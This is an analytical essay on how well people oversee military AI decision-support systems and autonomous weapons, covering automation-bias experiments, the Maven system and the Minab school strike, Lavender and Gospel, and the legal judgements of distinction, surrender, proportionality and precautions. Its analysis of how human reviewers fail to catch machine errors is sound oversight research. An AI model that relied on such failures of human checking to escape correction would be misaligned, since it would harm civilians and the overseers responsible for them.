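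*War Elephants* (Feldman, Dant and Dreany, 2024) proposes that specialist operators watch for patterns in how autonomous weapons behave rather than check every attack. The paper compares the weapons to elephants, whose handlers knew their animals well enough to notice when something was wrong. One person could watch far more weapons this way, and might notice a fault that someone looking at one target at a time would miss.

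The drawback is that a pattern only appears after several mistakes. If one attack in ten is wrong and the operator needs to see three wrong attacks to recognise the problem, the weapons will have made about 30 attacks by then. At one attack every 15 seconds, this takes seven and a half minutes, assuming the operator learns at once what each weapon hit.

Feldman and colleagues also warn that if a swarm loses its communications, it might attack its own drones or targets that nobody designated. They want a way to detect this and disengage the weapons. An operator's order to disengage may not reach such a swarm, so its developers would have to program it to stop by itself.

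## How well people check a machine's recommendation

Even with time to review every proposed attack, an operator protects civilians only by noticing which proposals are wrong. Many proposals now come from decision-support systems, which recommend attacks but do not fire weapons. Suppose such a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and a person must approve each attack. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of the errors lets 10 wrong attacks through, and one who catches 20 percent lets 40 through.

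### What a reviewer's mistakes cost

The calculation is

wrong attacks = recommendations × share that are wrong × (1 − share of errors caught).

Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice when one could have known better. A reviewer can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting advice that is right. Algorithm aversion is less likely to make the news, but a commander who rejects a correct warning may lose soldiers or attack later with a less precise weapon.

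| Illustrative reviewer | Wrong attacks approved, out of 50 | Good recommendations rejected, out of 950 | Approved attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 50 | 0 | 5.0 percent |
| Catches 20 percent of errors, rejects 2 percent of good advice | 40 | 19 | 4.1 percent |
| Catches 80 percent of errors, rejects 10 percent of good advice | 10 | 95 | 1.2 percent |
| Catches 80 percent of errors, rejects 40 percent of good advice | 10 | 380 | 1.7 percent |

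The last two reviewers stop the same number of wrong attacks, but the last one rejects four times as many good recommendations. A commander under pressure would probably not put up with that for long.

Better software helps less than one might expect if people check it less carefully. Suppose a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations and the reviewer catches 80 percent of them, so 10 wrong attacks get through. A system five times as accurate makes only 10 errors, but if the reviewer, who now rarely sees one, catches only 20 percent, 8 wrong attacks still get through. These numbers are invented, but the effect seems to be real. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people failed to catch automation's mistakes significantly more often when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

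How well a reviewer can check a recommendation also depends on what he can see. If software mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle, a second look at the picture may reveal the error. But if a database wrongly lists a building as a barracks, a reviewer who checks the recommendation against the same database will approve it, however careful he is.

### An aircraft quiz in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how readily people follow a machine's advice by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Participants learned to look at the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. They practised on five pictures without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to identify the aircraft in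 each of ten test pictures, where parts of it were obscured.

In about eight rounds out of nine, participants then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. They read either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that its testing and training were not finished. The researchers decided at random whether the advice would be right.

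People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The advice was right at random, so it would have contradicted their first answer about half the time. If people rarely changed an answer that the advice confirmed, they changed nearly half of the answers that it contradicted.

Knowledge of AI made a modest difference. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20 percent chance of switching. The chance rose to 25 percent for people with a moderate amount and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, a short introduction to AI could make soldiers more trusting instead of more careful. However, the survey compared different people and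 did not track anyone before and after training.

The switching rate does not measure automation bias, because about half of the advice was right. Participants also had good reason to listen to an adviser that had apparently been trained extensively, because they could hardly do the task themselves. On average, they got 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, or 53 percent, when guessing would have given 50 percent. People who did well in practice relied less on AI. Those with a perfect practice score switched 18 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25 percent for those who got every practice picture wrong.

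### The same quiz at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the quiz to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Comparable civilians | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers that were right | 52 percent | 77 percent |
| Switched after advice, according to the paper's tables | 23 percent | 14 percent |
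| Switched after advice, according to its text | 11.6 percent | 6.5 percent |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0 percent | 3.9 percent |
| Followed wrong AI advice, when the advice was wrong (model estimate) | 18.2 percent | 8.3 percent |
| "Algorithm aversion", as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1 percent | 44.4 percent |

The paper's tables and text give different switching rates, without explanation. The rates in the text are about half those in the tables. They may count only some of the switches, such as those that followed wrong advice, but nothing in the paper confirms this. In both sets of rates, the cadets switched about 60 percent as often as the civilians, so the comparison between the groups doesn't depend on which set is right.

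The two measures of automation bias differ because they count different rounds. The 9.0 percent for civilians and 3.9 percent for cadets are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could have made this error. The 18.2 and 8.3 percent cover only rounds in which the AI was wrong, which makes them more useful. On both measures, the cadets' rate is less than half the civilians'. The researchers left out the harder rounds because those pictures completely hid one of the three features, so nobody could be sure of the right answer.

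The paper also concludes that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, and about equally common in both groups. Its counts do not really support this. The civilians had 1,592 easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice should have been right in about 800 of them. The paper counts 718 of those 800, about nine in ten, as aversion. People are unlikely to have distrusted good advice that often. More likely, most had already given the right answer and had nothing to change when the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from other reasons for not switching, such as confidence in one's first answer.

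The same problem makes the cadets look better at catching errors than they probably were. They followed wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time, but a cadet whose first answer was wrong and matched the wrong advice seems to count as having rejected it, because he did not switch. If first answers were about as accurate as they were during practice, the cadets would have ended up wrong in roughly 31 percent of the rounds with wrong advice, and the civilians in roughly 66 percent.

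This estimate is rough, because accuracy in the easier rounds may have differed from accuracy in practice. But if it is close, most of the cadets' advantage came from recognising aircraft better, and less from being harder to mislead. A reviewer who cannot do the task without the machine will catch few of its errors, even if they are suitably wary of AI.

Cadets also considered how well tested the adviser was said to be. They switched 8.5 percent of the time when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it was not, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. The civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets adjust their trust to the evidence, which is what West Point tries to teach. In this experiment, though, the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one,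 so the cadets were trusting a label. How useful that habit is in an army depends on how good the testing behind the label is.

### What the quiz cannot show

The study cannot show that military training caused the difference in automation bias, because nobody assigned people to training at random. The cadets also knew more about AI than the civilians and were more often men (72 percent, compared with 43 percent). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for sex, age, practice scores and knowledge of AI, but they could not adjust for everything that leads someone to attend West Point.

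The civilians came from nine countries and took the quiz in 2022, three years before the cadets. Chatbots became popular in between, and many people found that AI can give wrong answers that sound confident. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology and that the average person still knows little about AI. Their reply addresses the concern that the two groups differed in skill better than the concern that they differed in how much they trusted AI.

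Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, overstates the study's findings. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers and a former Pentagon official, was more cautious. He told the outlet he thought the results suggested that training could reduce automation bias, but said that cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". Cadets are also students, with no experience of approving real strikes. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets the course director invited completed the survey, for a tiny bonus on their course grade and with no consequences for wrong answers.

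The quiz also tested only one kind of automation bias, the error of commission, in which a person acts on a machine's wrong advice. People can also make an error of omission, failing to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, an officer might not look for a school next to a target because the software did not flag one. The quiz could not detect errors of omission, since participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

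### Simulated decisions to kill

People deferred to the machine far more often in a task where they had no way to check its advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants played drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight grey pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each, four marked as containing enemies and four as containing civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember which mark it had carried and rate how sure they were. A robot then gave its opinion, and participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

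The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. The robot, whose advice was in fact random, introduced itself as fallible and told them that the decision was theirs.

| | First experiment (135 people, university sample) | Second experiment (423 people, online) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3 percent | 67.3 percent |
| Reversed the decision on whether to kill when the robot disagreed | 61.9 percent | 66.7 percent |
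| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1 percent | 65.0 percent |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8 percent | 41.3 percent |

In the second experiment, participants would have done better by tossing a coin whenever the robot disagreed with them. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their identification 67.9 percent of the time after a humanlike robot disagreed with them, and 65.1 percent of the time when a machine's disagreement appeared in a plain text box. The text-box result is relevant to targeting software, which usually displays text and symbols on a screen.

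Participants were less willing to change a verdict of "civilian" than a verdict of "enemy", so they did not treat the two kinds of misidentification as equal. They were also more likely to keep their answer when they felt sure of it. In the first experiment, those who kept their answer against the robot's advice had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed it.

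The percentages make the participants look more foolish than they were. They had only a faint memory of a picture that had flashed past, no feedback on who had been right in earlier rounds, and no reason to suspect that the advice was random, so it was reasonable to give way to a second opinion. Holbrook and colleagues also stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures, and suggest repeating it with soldiers and police. The experiments do show that telling people that a machine is fallible, and that they are responsible, doesn't protect them from its errors. People also need something to check the advice against. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could compare the picture with a guide, and automation bias was much less common.

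In war, people may have too little information to check a machine's recommendation, even when the picture stays on the screen. If the software reports that a blurred truck on a road is linked to an enemy unit, a reviewer can see that it is a truck but cannot confirm the link from the picture.

### Tests of remedies

Holbrook and colleagues suggest borrowing cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they rely on a machine. For example, the software could require people to deliberate for a while before it shows its advice, or give advice only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust, but the task was planning healthy meals.

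Asking people to commit to an answer before seeing the software's recommendation is evidently not enough by itself. Participants in both the aircraft quiz and the drone simulation did this and still gave up correct answers. It may have helped a little, but neither study had a group that saw the advice first, so the size of any benefit is unknown. Requiring reviewers to study each target first would also mean that the software no longer speeds up that part of the work, and an army that bought it for speed will be tempted to switch the requirement off.

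Explanations are another popular remedy, but they can backfire. In a 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Romeo and Conti conclude that the most effective designs make people think critically about a system's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A line such as "classified as a command post because of vehicle traffic" may reassure a reviewer without providing any new evidence.

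None of these studies measured how many errors a working targeting team catches. An army could measure this by planting known errors among the recommendations, much as airport security inserts images of weapons into scans of harmless luggage. It would need a safeguard that stops anyone from attacking the planted targets. Twenty planted errors would be enough to show whether reviewers catch closer to 80 percent (about 16) or 20 percent (about four). The planted errors would have to resemble the system's real ones, including mistakes in the underlying records, or the test would measure only how well people spot bad pictures.

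### Maven and the war against Iran

The United States used the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system, on a large scale in its 2026 war against Iran. The system is made by the American software company Palantir and grew out of Project Maven, the Pentagon's earlier effort to analyse drone footage. It combines satellite imagery, surveillance and other intelligence and presents the results to planners and commanders, but it does not launch weapons. The Washington Post reported in March that the military was using Maven to generate and rank targets during the operation, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

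Before the war, the best-known claim about Maven was that it reduced the number of people needed for targeting. Kahn and colleagues report that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with 20 people using Maven, performed about as well as the cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They take the comparison from a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University.

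Even if the two teams found and processed targets equally fast, the comparison doesn't show how many errors each team caught. Some of the 2,000 people presumably moved information between computers that could not exchange it, and an army can cut that work without loss. Others may have noticed that a photograph was old or that a building had changed hands. An army that cuts both kinds of work needs to know how much of this checking it has lost.

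American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Staff used to spend hours listing proposed targets and assessing whether each one fitted the operation's aims. With Maven, much of this work took minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads U.S. Central Command, said AI helped his staff process vast amounts of information while humans kept final authority over what to attack and when.

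A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, though each may have received more thought than that, since many people work in parallel and planners may have studied some targets for years. At that scale, even a small error rate matters. If 1 percent of the targets were wrong, reviewers would have had ten to find, and a team that caught 80 percent of those would still have missed two.

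### Lavender and Gospel

Israel has used two decision-support systems in Gaza, Lavender and Gospel. Kahn and colleagues say they recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. The controversy is over how carefully people reviewed their recommendations.

According to early reports, operators had only seconds to decide on a strike after Lavender generated a potential target. In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues call this "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that human commanders were willing to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. Their only source for this is a Washington Post article from December 2024. The paper also misdescribes the Aegis system's role in the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655, so its footnote is weak evidence for settling such a serious dispute.

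The two accounts can also both be true. The confidence level determines how many wrong names reach the reviewers, and the review determines how many of those are removed. If commanders accept a level at which 100 of 1,000 names are wrong, a reviewer who catches 80 percent of the errors still lets 20 through. If they insist on a level at which only 10 are wrong, a reviewer who catches none lets 10 through. Showing that the errors came from the commanders' threshold rather than from hasty review therefore does not defend the system, but moves responsibility to the more senior people who decided in advance what error rate to accept.

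The time a review needs depends on what the reviewer has to find out. A few seconds may be enough to see that a vehicle is a tank. No picture can show whether a named man belongs to an armed group, so the reviewer has to go back to the intercepted calls, informants or records that put him on the list. In a few seconds, a reviewer can do little more than confirm that the strike is aimed at the person the software named. To settle the dispute, outsiders would need logs of how long reviewers took, how often they rejected a recommendation, and how often later evidence proved them wrong.

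### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Trump administration at first blamed Iranian forces, but weapons analysts identified fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have.

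The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and had not published its findings by late October. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence. In October, officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months and that senior officials wanted to hold it back until after the November midterm elections. Officially, the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way.

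Most of what is publicly known about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials who described the investigation to Bloomberg. Many other outlets have repeated their account, which makes it look better confirmed than it is.

By this account, the trouble began with an outdated record. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and American databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite pictures going back almost a decade showed that walls and separate entrances now divided the school from the military area, and that it had a playground with sports markings. The New Indian Express reports that an intelligence analyst noticed some of these changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

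Several people could still have caught the error. The Pentagon has teams that map where civilians are and look for less dangerous ways to attack, but it had cut their staff, and none of their members reviewed the site. The order for an overwhelming first assault also left less time to finalise targets. According to the Bloomberg investigation, also relayed in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, some staff at Central Command relied heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting faulty intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was to blame.

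If the officials are right, staff in the Minab case made an error of omission, which the aircraft quiz could not measure. They apparently took the absence of a warning as a sign that someone or something had checked, whereas the crews in the Patriot shootdowns believed what their screens showed. The officials and Palantir can both be telling the truth, because software that does exactly what its maker promises is still dangerous when people believe it does more.

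No public evidence shows that AI identified the school as a military site or decided to attack it. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) states that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the site as a target. That remains unconfirmed, and it could mean only that Maven passed on what the database already contained. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. This was an opinion rather than a finding, though it would fit Admiral Cooper's description of how the command worked. The anonymous officials describe over-reliance on AI as one of several contributing causes.

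It is hard to say how much that cause contributed. Without Maven, the wrong record would still have been in the database, and a planner in a hurry might have copied it onto a target list by hand. But planners would probably have prepared fewer targets in the time available, and spending hours on each would have given someone more chances to look at a recent picture, in which a playground is easy to recognise. The published investigation might show whether anyone opened such a picture before the strike, which would be better evidence of AI's role than whether a person pressed the final button.

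A fact-finding mission backed by the United Nations found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, one in Minab and a second at Lamerd. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reported, as having "accomplished nothing for human rights". The finding concerns US conduct, whatever software its planners used. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer saw the school strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. On what is known so far, the missiles went where people had sent them, and the danger lay in the choice of target.

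Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the functions had already found some anomalies. This is a sensible use of software, which can compare thousands of old records with new pictures. But it gives staff a better reason to assume that a target without a flag is safe to strike, and nobody has published how many outdated records the functions miss. The functions also cannot find a warning like the analyst's note from 2019 unless someone connects Maven to the system that holds it.

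## The legal and moral judgements an attack requires

A recent photograph would probably have spared the school in Minab, because nobody thinks it is right to fire missiles at pupils. Many attacks are harder to judge. Two officers can agree on everything a picture shows and still disagree about whether to attack, and sometimes the picture does not show the most important fact.

Suppose an armed man is standing beside a house in a village near the front. A small attack drone 300 metres away is flying towards him at 100 km/h and will reach him in about 11 seconds. He looks up, and his rifle falls to the ground. The rule of distinction now requires a judgement about whether he is still a lawful target. Proportionality requires one about whether the harm to anyone in the house would be excessive, and precautions require one about whether someone should call off the attack. A commander, a pilot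 or a programmer who wrote the drone's rules months ago might make these judgements.

### Whether he is still a target

An enemy soldier in uniform is a lawful target at almost any time, even while asleep. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), stresses that an attacker needs to recognise the uniform but does not need to know what the soldier intends. Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen who advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, defends autonomous weapons against nearly all the usual objections.

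A civilian is a lawful target only while taking a direct part in the fighting. The Red Cross examples that Heller cites include firing at the enemy, marking targets and bringing ammunition to soldiers at the front. Standing outside a house with a rifle is not among them, so a man doing so could be a lawful target or a farmer worried about looters.

| What the man does | If he is an enemy soldier | If he is a civilian |
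|---|---|---|
| Stands there with the rifle | Lawful target | Protected, unless he is taking a direct part in the fighting |
| Drops it and raises his hands | Protected, because he has surrendered | Protected |
| Drops it and runs | Probably still a lawful target | Protected, unless he is still taking part |
| Drops it and collapses, too badly wounded to fight | Protected | Protected |
| Drops it and directs artillery fire by radio | Lawful target | Lawful target while he does so |

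For the first second, a camera may see the same thing in the last four rows.

The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions protects a fighter who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". According to the Red Cross's commentary, soldiers generally do this by laying down their arms and raising their hands, or by coming out of shelter with a white flag. The man beside the house has done half of what soldiers generally do to show that they are surrendering.

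The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks machines will struggle to recognise surrender, because its signs vary between places and armies, so recognising it means recognising an intention. Heller replies that legal protection depends on what people do. A soldier who wants to surrender but keeps shooting is a lawful target, and one who raises his hands is protected even if his enemies suspect a trick. A machine therefore has a limited number of gestures to recognise, and Heller cites another researcher's view that existing weapons can recognise raised hands.

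Heller is right that private thoughts don't matter, but he makes the gestures of surrender sound more like a closed list than they are. The commentary describes what soldiers do "in general", and the treaty also protects anyone whom an attacker should, in the circumstances, recognise as out of the fight. A man with a shattered arm may drop his rifle but be unable to raise his hands, and software that looks only for raised hands would not recognise that he is out of the fight.

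Civilians can be harder still. In 2012, Human Rights Watch imagined a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. It argued that a person would recognise the fear and the game, whereas an autonomous weapon might detect two armed people and a third running towards it. Heller thinks software could often tell a toy from a real gun, or understand the mother if she shouted "stop playing". But he concedes that a human soldier would be better at recognising play if the guns look real and she shouts nothing so clear. General-purpose AI models have become much better since 2012 at describing what people in a picture are doing, so Heller may have conceded more than he would need to today. The small model on an attack drone may not have improved as much.

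A fighter can also pretend to surrender. Heller doubts that people detect such tricks any better than machines, since the tricks have worked on people for centuries. He adds that a machine with no instinct for self-preservation could wait longer to see whether the fighter reaches for his weapon. This is a good point about a robot on the ground, but a drone a few seconds from impact can wait only by breaking off its dive.

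### How much harm would be excessive

Suppose the man is an enemy soldier who picks up his rifle again and presses himself against the wall of the house. He is a lawful target, but a family may be inside. Whoever decides whether to attack must estimate the civilian harm and the military advantage, then judge whether the harm would be excessive in comparison.

Software can help most with the first estimate. If there is a 40 percent chance that four people are at home, and each would have a 25 percent chance of being killed by the blast, the expected harm is 0.4 × 4 × 0.25 = 0.4 deaths. Armies already have methods for estimating such harm, and Heller reports that engineers could program these methods into a weapon.

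The military advantage of killing the man depends on the commander's plan, even when the picture and the expected harm are the same. If he is a straggler in a village that the army intends to bypass, killing him gains almost nothing. If he is the lookout for an ambush on a column that will pass in ten minutes, killing him may save many lives.

In *Perspectives on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2017 collection from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), the security analyst Paul Scharre explains that soldiers have to understand the outcome their commander wants as well as the order itself, so that they can depart from the order when it no longer serves that outcome. He wrote that machines could not understand human intent. That claim is dated as a general statement about AI, because current models can read an order and explain its purpose reasonably well. But a drone that has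 lost its radio link has only the plan as it stood when the link failed.

To judge whether civilian harm is excessive, the legal scholar Elliot Winter suggests measuring both the harm and the military advantage in lives. If an ambush would kill ten soldiers, and killing the lookout makes it 20 percentage points less likely, the attack saves two soldiers on average, against 0.4 civilian deaths. Killing the straggler saves almost no one. The method gives sensible answers here, but only because someone has decided that a soldier's life and a civilian's life count equally. A programmer who writes that weighting into the software makes a moral decision for every later attack.

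Other cases are harder to measure in lives. Heller himself rejects Winter's method as a general solution, citing the comparison between destroying one tank with four soldiers in it and wrecking infrastructure that civilians depend on. He accepts that machines will struggle with proportionality in some settings, but replies that the standard is so vague that people probably do no better. That vagueness supports his case less than he wants, because without knowing the right answers, nobody can show that people reach them less often than machines do.

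He also replies that some cases are easy. An attack on a submarine far out at sea endangers few or no civilians, and the death of someone as important as Osama bin Laden would justify any harm short of massive harm. More accurate weapons also make close cases rarer, because they kill fewer bystanders. A very small charge might kill the man at the wall and leave the family unhurt.

A weapon can hit exactly where it is aimed and still hit the wrong person. Heller writes that attacks with a tiny drone carrying three grams of explosive would always be proportionate if the user directed it at military objectives, because the expected civilian harm would be zero. That is true only if the recognition software never mistakes a civilian for the target.

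### Calling off the attack

The duty to take precautions continues after launch. An attacker must cancel or suspend an attack on learning that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. If the man a drone is targeting raises his hands five seconds before impact, a pilot with a live picture and working controls must try to steer it aside. The pilot cannot see him surrender if jamming has already cut the link.

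The attacker's knowledge therefore matters a great deal. Heller gives the example of a soldier who fires a rocket at an ammunition depot with only a few civilians nearby. While the rocket is in the air, dozens more arrive and are killed. The soldier has committed no war crime, because he expected the attack to be proportionate. This is fair to him, but it also means that if a weapon sends back no picture, its user doesn't get the information that would oblige him to stop.

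Neil Davison, an adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, argues in the UNODA collection that the three duties bind the people who plan, decide on and carry out an attack, who cannot transfer them to a machine. These people must therefore choose a weapon, and a way of using it, that lets them make the necessary judgements. He gives the example of a mobile weapon that searches a wide area for a long time without supervision, whose users may be unable to judge proportionality or react when circumstances change.

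Davison and Heller are partly answering different questions. Heller asks whether the weapon's attacks would break the law less often than a soldier's, while Davison asks whether the commander can still do what the law requires of him. Even if a drone had an excellent record of recognising surrender, its commander might be unable to tell whether its next attack would be proportionate.

Software could help with precautions too. If a drone can recognise raised hands, it can break off its dive after the link to its operator fails, when no person can stop it. If it breaks off by mistake, the army loses a drone and may leave an enemy free to fight on, but a mistaken attack kills someone who has surrendered. Even people who would never let software start an attack therefore have good reason to let it cancel one that a person ordered. One reason an army might not want this function is that enemy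 soldiers would soon learn to raise their hands at every drone. But they can do the same to a human pilot, who still has to treat it as a surrender.

### Arkin's robot soldier

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has designed software called an ethical governor, which is meant to keep a robot within the law when it attacks. The software first checks a proposed attack against prohibitions from the law of war and the army's rules of engagement, and blocks the attack if it would violate any of them. It then checks whether a human commander has obligated the robot to attack, and blocks the attack if not.

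In the UNODA collection, Arkin gives several reasons why robots might eventually obey the law better than soldiers, though he expected such technology to be "likely a decade or two away" from use in battle, which would mean between 2027 and 2037. A robot need not shoot first to save itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It feels no fear or anger. It may have better sensors, and can combine information from many sources faster than a person. Its designers can also avoid the "scenario fulfillment" that investigators suspected in the Vincennes case. A robot serving beside soldiers could also record their crimes, and they might behave better if they knew this.

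A frightened infantryman who meets an armed man at ten metres may shoot him even as he drops his rifle. A robot could wait, because if the man turned out to be hostile, the army would lose a robot rather than a soldier. This is a strong reason to send a robot instead of an infantryman.

A robot's not needing to defend itself is a much weaker reason to let it choose its targets than to use it at all, because a pilot who flies a drone from several kilometres away isn't defending himself either. Most of the benefit comes from taking the person out of danger, which remote control already does. A person can also view the pictures from better sensors, and a robot can report war crimes without being able to fire. Freedom from anger and preconceptions is more specific to autonomy, since a pilot in a safe place can still hate the enemy or be exhausted. The Tornado case of 2003 gives Arkin some support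 on preconceptions, because Patriot would have corrected its classification if the crew had waited, but the computer made the original error.

The governor also depends on the software that describes the scene. A rule against attacking people who have surrendered does not protect them if the recognition software still labels them as armed. Arkin also acknowledges that ethical rules are usually abstract, that their terms mean different things in different contexts, and that two rules may conflict in the same situation. A programmer would need to define "unable to fight" in a way that software could apply to camera images of, for example, an injured man lying beside a rifle.

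### The idealised soldier

Heller thinks critics who complain that machines lack judgement are wrong to compare them with an imagined soldier who sees clearly, reasons calmly and controls his trigger finger. In his retelling of the story of the children with toy guns, the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and recently saw a friend die. The children are 15 years old, and there is heavy fighting all around them. This soldier may well mistake the mother's fear for anger, or shoot by reflex.

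The research he cites shows that such mistakes are common:

| People tested | What they had to do | Result, as Heller reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Police officers under high anxiety | Shoot armed suspects but not surrendering ones | Wrong responses nearly doubled, to almost 20 percent |
| Norwegian cadets who had gone without sleep | Respond to an order to shoot at people not positively identified as combatants | 59 percent were willing to obey |
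| American military cadets | Tell guns from tools at a glance | They mistook more tools for guns after seeing Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing |
| Experienced naval air-defence officers | Judge the threat from approaching aircraft | They showed the same biases as trainees |

Heller adds two real cases of misidentification. In 2015, American forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan, killing dozens of civilians. They mistook it for a Taliban base, partly because its arches resembled those of a base nearby, although arches are common in that region. In Kabul in 2021, a drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military had been expecting an Islamic State attack from a car of the same make and model in the same place, and the crew discounted signs that it had the wrong car. Heller also cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70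 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq.

He does not think training can solve the problem. Telling people about their biases has shown no consistent benefit, and the more promising methods require them to slow down and consider alternatives, which soldiers under fire often cannot do. So he would have people make the judgement before launch.

### Does the machine err less?

This makes it hard to claim that people reliably get these judgements right, but it does not show that a given machine gets them wrong less often. If anxious police officers make the wrong choice in 20 percent of cases, a machine that errs in 5 percent would be a great improvement, and one that errs in 40 percent would be far worse. Heller gives no error rate for a machine on that task.

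Heller's figures for machines come from easier tasks. One system sorted photographs of consumer goods with 94.78 percent accuracy, about as well as people. Another recognised certain types of weapon with nearly 95 percent certainty. Neither system had to tell surrender from flight or decide whether a civilian was taking part in the fighting. Heller cites no experiment that gave the same battlefield judgements to soldiers and to an autonomous weapon, and he writes that there is no obvious way to compare how well they detect feigned surrender. Arkin cites none in his chapter either.

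Researchers should be able to compare how well pilots and software recognise ordinary surrender. They could film actors who surrender, run away, collapse or reach for a radio, and show the same clips to rested pilots, exhausted pilots and the software. If one group misjudged 20 percent of the clips and another 10 percent, about 200 independent clips for each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The researchers would also have to count the lawful targets that each group let go, because software could avoid mistaken killings by never firing. Proportionality would be harder to test, since experienced commanders might disagree about the right answers.

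The comparison between humans and autonomous weapons also depends on which human is chosen. Heller dismisses the argument from compassion partly because most modern warfare is remote, so bomber crews and drone operators hardly see the people they kill. But much of his evidence of human error comes from fear, noise and physical exhaustion, which also affect a distant operator less, so remoteness weakens part of his argument from panic too. An autonomous drone should often be compared with a pilot at a screen, who has some time and is in less danger than an infantryman.

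The Kabul and hospital strikes are a partial answer to this, because they show that distance does not prevent terrible mistakes. But it isn't clear that autonomy would have prevented them. In Kabul, the mistake was in what people believed about the car, and recognition software told to look for that make and model could have found the same car.

Machines can also reproduce human prejudice. Human Rights Watch and its partner organisations named algorithmic bias among the dangers of autonomous weapons in November 2026. If the people who labelled the training pictures tended to mistake tools for guns when men in robes held them, the software may learn to make the same mistake.

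Even a lower average error rate would not settle whether autonomous weapons should replace human judgement. Tired recruits make many mistakes, but they don't all make the same one at once. Scharre points out in the UNODA collection that weapons with the same software can all fail at the same time, and that a faulty one might keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

Heller argues that if an autonomous weapon spared more civilians than soldiers would, the duty to take constant care of civilians would oblige a state to use it. That is a reasonable reading of the law. It gives a state a reason to test whether the weapon would spare more civilians, but does not oblige the state to field it before someone has done that test.

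### What better technology could not answer

Better technology could answer many of the objections so far. Engineers may develop software that recognises a half-finished surrender or a children's game, and a better radio link could send it updates on the commander's plan. But engineers cannot work out how many civilian deaths are excessive by improving a camera, though they can make a weapon follow a limit that someone else has chosen. Improving the weapons also strengthens one objection, that states may go to war more readily if they can do so without losing soldiers. Heller calls this the most persuasive argument against autonomous weapons, though he thinks it applies to most modern weapons.

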